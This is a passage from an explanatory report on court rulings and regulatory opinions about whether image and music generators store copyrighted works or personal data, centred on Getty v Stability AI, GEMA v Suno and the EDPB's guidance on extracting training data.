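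Getty's own experiments could not show that either. Hany Farid, who co-wrote the image-to-image membership test described earlier, ran them with Getty's solicitors. They used captions from Getty's website, reworded captions, invented captions in the same style, and short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art". Versions 1.2 to 2.1 all produced watermarks. Versions XL and 1.6 produced none in 2,600 attempts, although separate tests produced one watermarked picture from XL and three from 1.6. The experts on both sides agreed that Getty's prompts probably overstated how common the watermarks were.

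Stability generated 4,000 pictures with each of four versions of its model, using 1,000 prompts from real users. It found no watermarks, even in pictures from version 1.4, which it admitted had produced them to a "non-trivial" extent. The test was therefore too small to be informative. If one picture in 10,000 carried a watermark, a test of 4,000 pictures would find none about two-thirds of the time. At that rate, the 690 million pictures that one article attributed to Stability's own services would include about 69,000 with watermarks.

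### Which prompts counted

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted an experimental result only if real users would type that kind of prompt. She rejected the caption-based prompts. Among 10,000 prompts from Stability's customers, only one shared five or more words with a Getty caption, the common phrase "a flower in the middle of the desert". Users of Getty's own image generator entered prompts with this much overlap about 15 times per 10,000. She accepted "news photo" and "vector art" because there was evidence that real users typed them.

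The same standard would change how much weight the business card evidence carries. A customer might type the listing title, "plumber business card template", so the 118 matching cards out of 500 would carry considerable weight. The 31 matches out of 50 from a print shop's complete caption show memorisation more clearly, but a court could dismiss them as contrived.

| Stable Diffusion version | Watermarks the judge accepted in ordinary UK use | Marks infringed |
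|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.4, through Stability's own services | iStock and Getty Images | iStock |
| 2.1 | Getty Images | Getty Images |
| XL and 1.6 | None | None |

Stability was not liable for copies of the first versions of Stable Diffusion that people downloaded from the pages of the university group that developed them. Getty's claim over its "Getty Images" mark also failed for versions 1.2 to 1.4. The "news photo" prompts had produced that mark, but Getty made arguments about particular examples only after it saw the draft judgment.

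The finding for XL and 1.6 depended largely on a lack of evidence. Stability's internal chats showed that an early build of XL drew watermarks in every other picture, and that staff removed watermarked images from the training data before release. Users had complained online about earlier versions, but Getty's staff and lawyers searched Reddit, Twitter and Discord and found no complaints about XL or 1.6. This is good evidence that watermarks became much rarer.

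The court's finding is weaker evidence that no UK user ever received a watermark. If people in the UK made ten million pictures with these versions, a rate of one in a million would put a watermark on about ten of them. Neither side's experiments could detect a rate that low, so Getty lost the point because it had the burden of proof. Stability held better evidence, more than 243 million pictures made by users of its DreamStudio service, but Getty did not pursue them after Stability described the cost of transferring and storing them. If a search of 100,000 of these pictures, chosen at random, had found no watermarks, it would have put the rate for DreamStudio below about 0.003%.

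### A misspelt watermark

The legal test for each watermark depended on its spelling. Under section 10(1) of the Trade Marks Act 1994, using an identical sign for identical goods or services infringes without proof of confusion. Under section 10(2), using a similar sign can infringe, but the owner must show that the public is likely to be confused.

The iStock marks on a picture of spaceships were identical to the registered name. The clearest Getty mark from a real user was on a picture of a Japanese temple garden and seemed to read "imaiges". The judge thought an ordinary viewer would notice the extra letter, so the section 10(1) claim over the Getty mark failed. The mark on a picture of Barack Obama was nearly perfect, with only a stray apostrophe, but the picture was generated from a Getty caption, and she left it out of the comparison.

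Getty's claim over the temple picture succeeded under section 10(2). The judge found that a significant share of users would think Getty had supplied the picture or had licensed its photographs for training. One user had written to Getty to ask whether such pictures were legal to use and how Stable Diffusion licensed its material. The judge held Stability responsible for the marks, not the person who typed the prompt, because the company controlled the training data.

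If image generators spelled better, the marks they copy would be easier to challenge, because a trade mark owner does not have to prove confusion when the copy is perfect. But the judge in Getty's case against Stability called her trade mark findings "historic and extremely limited in scope". She rejected the claim that the marks damaged Getty's reputation or gave Stability an unfair advantage, partly because users tend to discard watermarked pictures. She could not say how many infringing pictures there had been, because the generator draws each mark differently.

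### Whether the weights are a copy

Getty dropped its copyright claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and dropped its claim about copied pictures after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them. Its remaining copyright claim was about the model itself. UK law forbids importing or distributing an "article" that is an "infringing copy", which can include something made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

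Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because training had required copies of its photographs. It did not argue that the weights contained the photographs. The judge agreed that an article can be intangible, so a downloaded file could qualify, but she held that something that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy. An earlier case had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy during the fraction of a second in which it held copied data, whereas she found that the weights had never held any.

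Part of the evidence for this was that the weights of the first versions take up only 3.44 gigabytes, while the web collection behind the model takes up about 220 terabytes. The weights are too small to store the whole collection, but they could store a few images. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can reproduce some training images almost exactly, as the extraction studies described earlier also found. However, Getty offered no evidence that the model had memorised any Getty photographs. The ruling therefore does not settle how the law treats a photograph that a tester can extract from the model, such as the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz.

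In a short ruling of 16 December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point. She described it as a question of law on which reasonable lawyers might disagree and that no court had considered before. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings, and noted that the company had retired all the versions concerned. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) that the Court of Appeal would hear the case that week. No appeal judgment appears to have come out by early December 2026.

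If Getty wins its appeal, the ruling might not affect hosted services. Getty's claim covers model weights that people download in the UK, and it accepted that using DreamStudio, Stability's hosted service, does not bring a copy of the model into the country. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that this would leave Stability a workaround. A developer could be liable for publishing a model's weights but not for selling images made with the same weights on a foreign server.

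### Songs stored in a model

A Munich court reached a very different result on 31 July 2026. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued Suno, an American company with a music generator. The case concerned six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno did not dispute that it had trained version 3 of its generator on them.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the music generator reproduced the songs in response to fairly simple prompts. The court concluded that the generator had memorised the songs, and that memorising a work in a model counts as reproducing it. It also held that memorisation is not covered by the exception in European law for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them for patterns.

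The ruling also covers training outside Europe. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* describes it as the first European decision to hold that training carried out entirely outside the EU can create liability in Germany. The court applied American copyright law to that training and rejected Suno's defence of fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* adds that only collecting societies can sue on this basis in Germany over acts in the United States. A photographer therefore could not bring the same claim directly.

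The facts explain much of the difference from the Getty case. GEMA could point to songs that came out of the generator, whereas Getty did not claim that the weights contained its photographs. The law also differed, because the Munich court applied the general right to control reproduction, while the London court had to interpret the phrase "infringing copy". Even so, the two courts' descriptions of weights are hard to reconcile, since the London judge described them as the product of learned patterns and the Munich court found that they can hold a work.

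The Munich order could be hard to comply with. Suno must stop storing the six songs "as parameters or other data structures", according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets €250,000 penalty per breach*. An output filter would not meet that requirement, because it leaves the weights unchanged. The image research in the previous section suggests that switching off a few neurons would not be enough either, since an adjusted input can still recover images that seemed to have been removed. Suno might have to retrain the model or stop offering it in Germany.

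The judgment is not final, as CMS notes. The same court had ruled for GEMA against OpenAI in November 2025 in a case about song lyrics, and that decision is under appeal. Neither case concerned pictures. The court's reasoning would seem to cover a photograph that a generator reproduces from a simple prompt, but not a loose resemblance in style.

### Ease of extraction as a legal test

Mark Lemley, a copyright scholar at Stanford, and the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper argued in 2026 that a model probably contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. This view fits the American legal definition of a copy, a material object from which someone can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with the help of a machine. It would also avoid treating a model as a copy of everything in its training data. However, it is hard to decide how much effort still counts as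 straightforward.

Two ordinary words often brought out the iStock watermark in versions 1.2 to 1.4, so on this view those versions probably contained the mark, though not necessarily any of the photographs beneath it. Getty's team tried 2,600 times to produce a watermark with version XL and never succeeded, so by the same argument that version probably did not contain the mark.

A rarer string is harder to classify. Suppose a generator prints a particular stored telephone number on one business card in a thousand. Someone who already knows the number has a 95% chance of finding it among 3,000 cards. If the generator instead got the area code right and invented the other seven digits, the number would appear by chance in about one in 2,700 batches of 3,000 cards.

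The stored number appears on about one card in 1,000, but someone who doesn't know it could still find it by looking for repeats. In 5,000 cards it would appear about five times, while the chance of any invented number appearing three times is about 1 in 3,000, excluding placeholders such as 123-456-7890. A researcher with an open model can easily generate 5,000 cards, but no ordinary customer would. The model contains the number if the legal test is what a determined expert can recover, but probably doesn't if the test is what users receive in normal use.

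In the invented example, steering kept the stock photograph's number off every card made with the listing title without changing the weights. A company that runs the generator on its own servers could argue that the photograph is no longer straightforward to extract. That argument would fail for a company that publishes the weights, because anyone could switch the steering off.

The plumber would have no copyright claim over the digits even if an extraction succeeded. The photographer might have a claim over the photograph, and the designer over the card's artwork.

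### American cases about images

The main American cases concern recognisable characters and works more than rendered text. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in federal court in Los Angeles in June 2025. Their complaint set images of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek beside pictures Midjourney had generated. Midjourney denies infringement and relies on fair use.

US copyright law can protect a character, so a new picture of Shrek may infringe even if no training image shows him in that pose. The methods described earlier for detecting near-copies would miss such a picture, but they could help to support the narrower claim that a generator had stored a particular film still.

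In another case, artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and other companies, partly on the theory that Stable Diffusion's weights contain copies of their work. In August 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco found that theory plausible enough to proceed, but did not decide whether it was true. Getty has a parallel case against Stability AI in the same court, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*.

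### When a stored number is personal data

European data protection law also focuses on extraction, but it is stricter in that it covers information about an identifiable person, however short or unoriginal, such as a sole trader's mobile number.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting that data from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining the data through ordinary queries, whether intentionally or not. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

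The generator that prints a number on one card in a thousand would probably fail the second condition, at least for that prompt. If customers made a million such cards, about a thousand would carry the number, even if no customer was trying to get it. A small test cannot show that the risk is insignificant. When the prompt is the listing title, the steered generator's true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 6,000 cards in a million.

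The opinion suggests testing models against several kinds of attack, including membership inference and the reproduction of training data. The membership tests described earlier do little better than guessing on large general models, so passing one is weak evidence that a model has not memorised its training data. Extraction tests with realistic prompts, repeated over many seeds, would be more informative. In July 2025 the French regulator, CNIL, published guidance on how developers should assess whether data protection law applies to a model, including by trying to extract personal data from it.

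If a model is not anonymous, the developer needs a legal basis for handling the data in it, and people may be able to ask for access or deletion. The opinion also says regulators can order a developer to erase unlawfully used data and, in some cases, the model itself.

An invented number may happen to belong to someone, but printing it does not extract anything from the training data. The matched controls described earlier can help a developer show whether a number was invented or extracted, provided the tests leave out prompts that supply a number.

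For the card in the example, the developer first has to find out whether the phone number belongs to a real person. If the designer made it up for the stock photograph, the three remaining cards in 500 probably disclose nothing about a real person. If it is a real plumber's mobile number, each of those cards discloses personal data, even if the photographer never objects to the copied picture.
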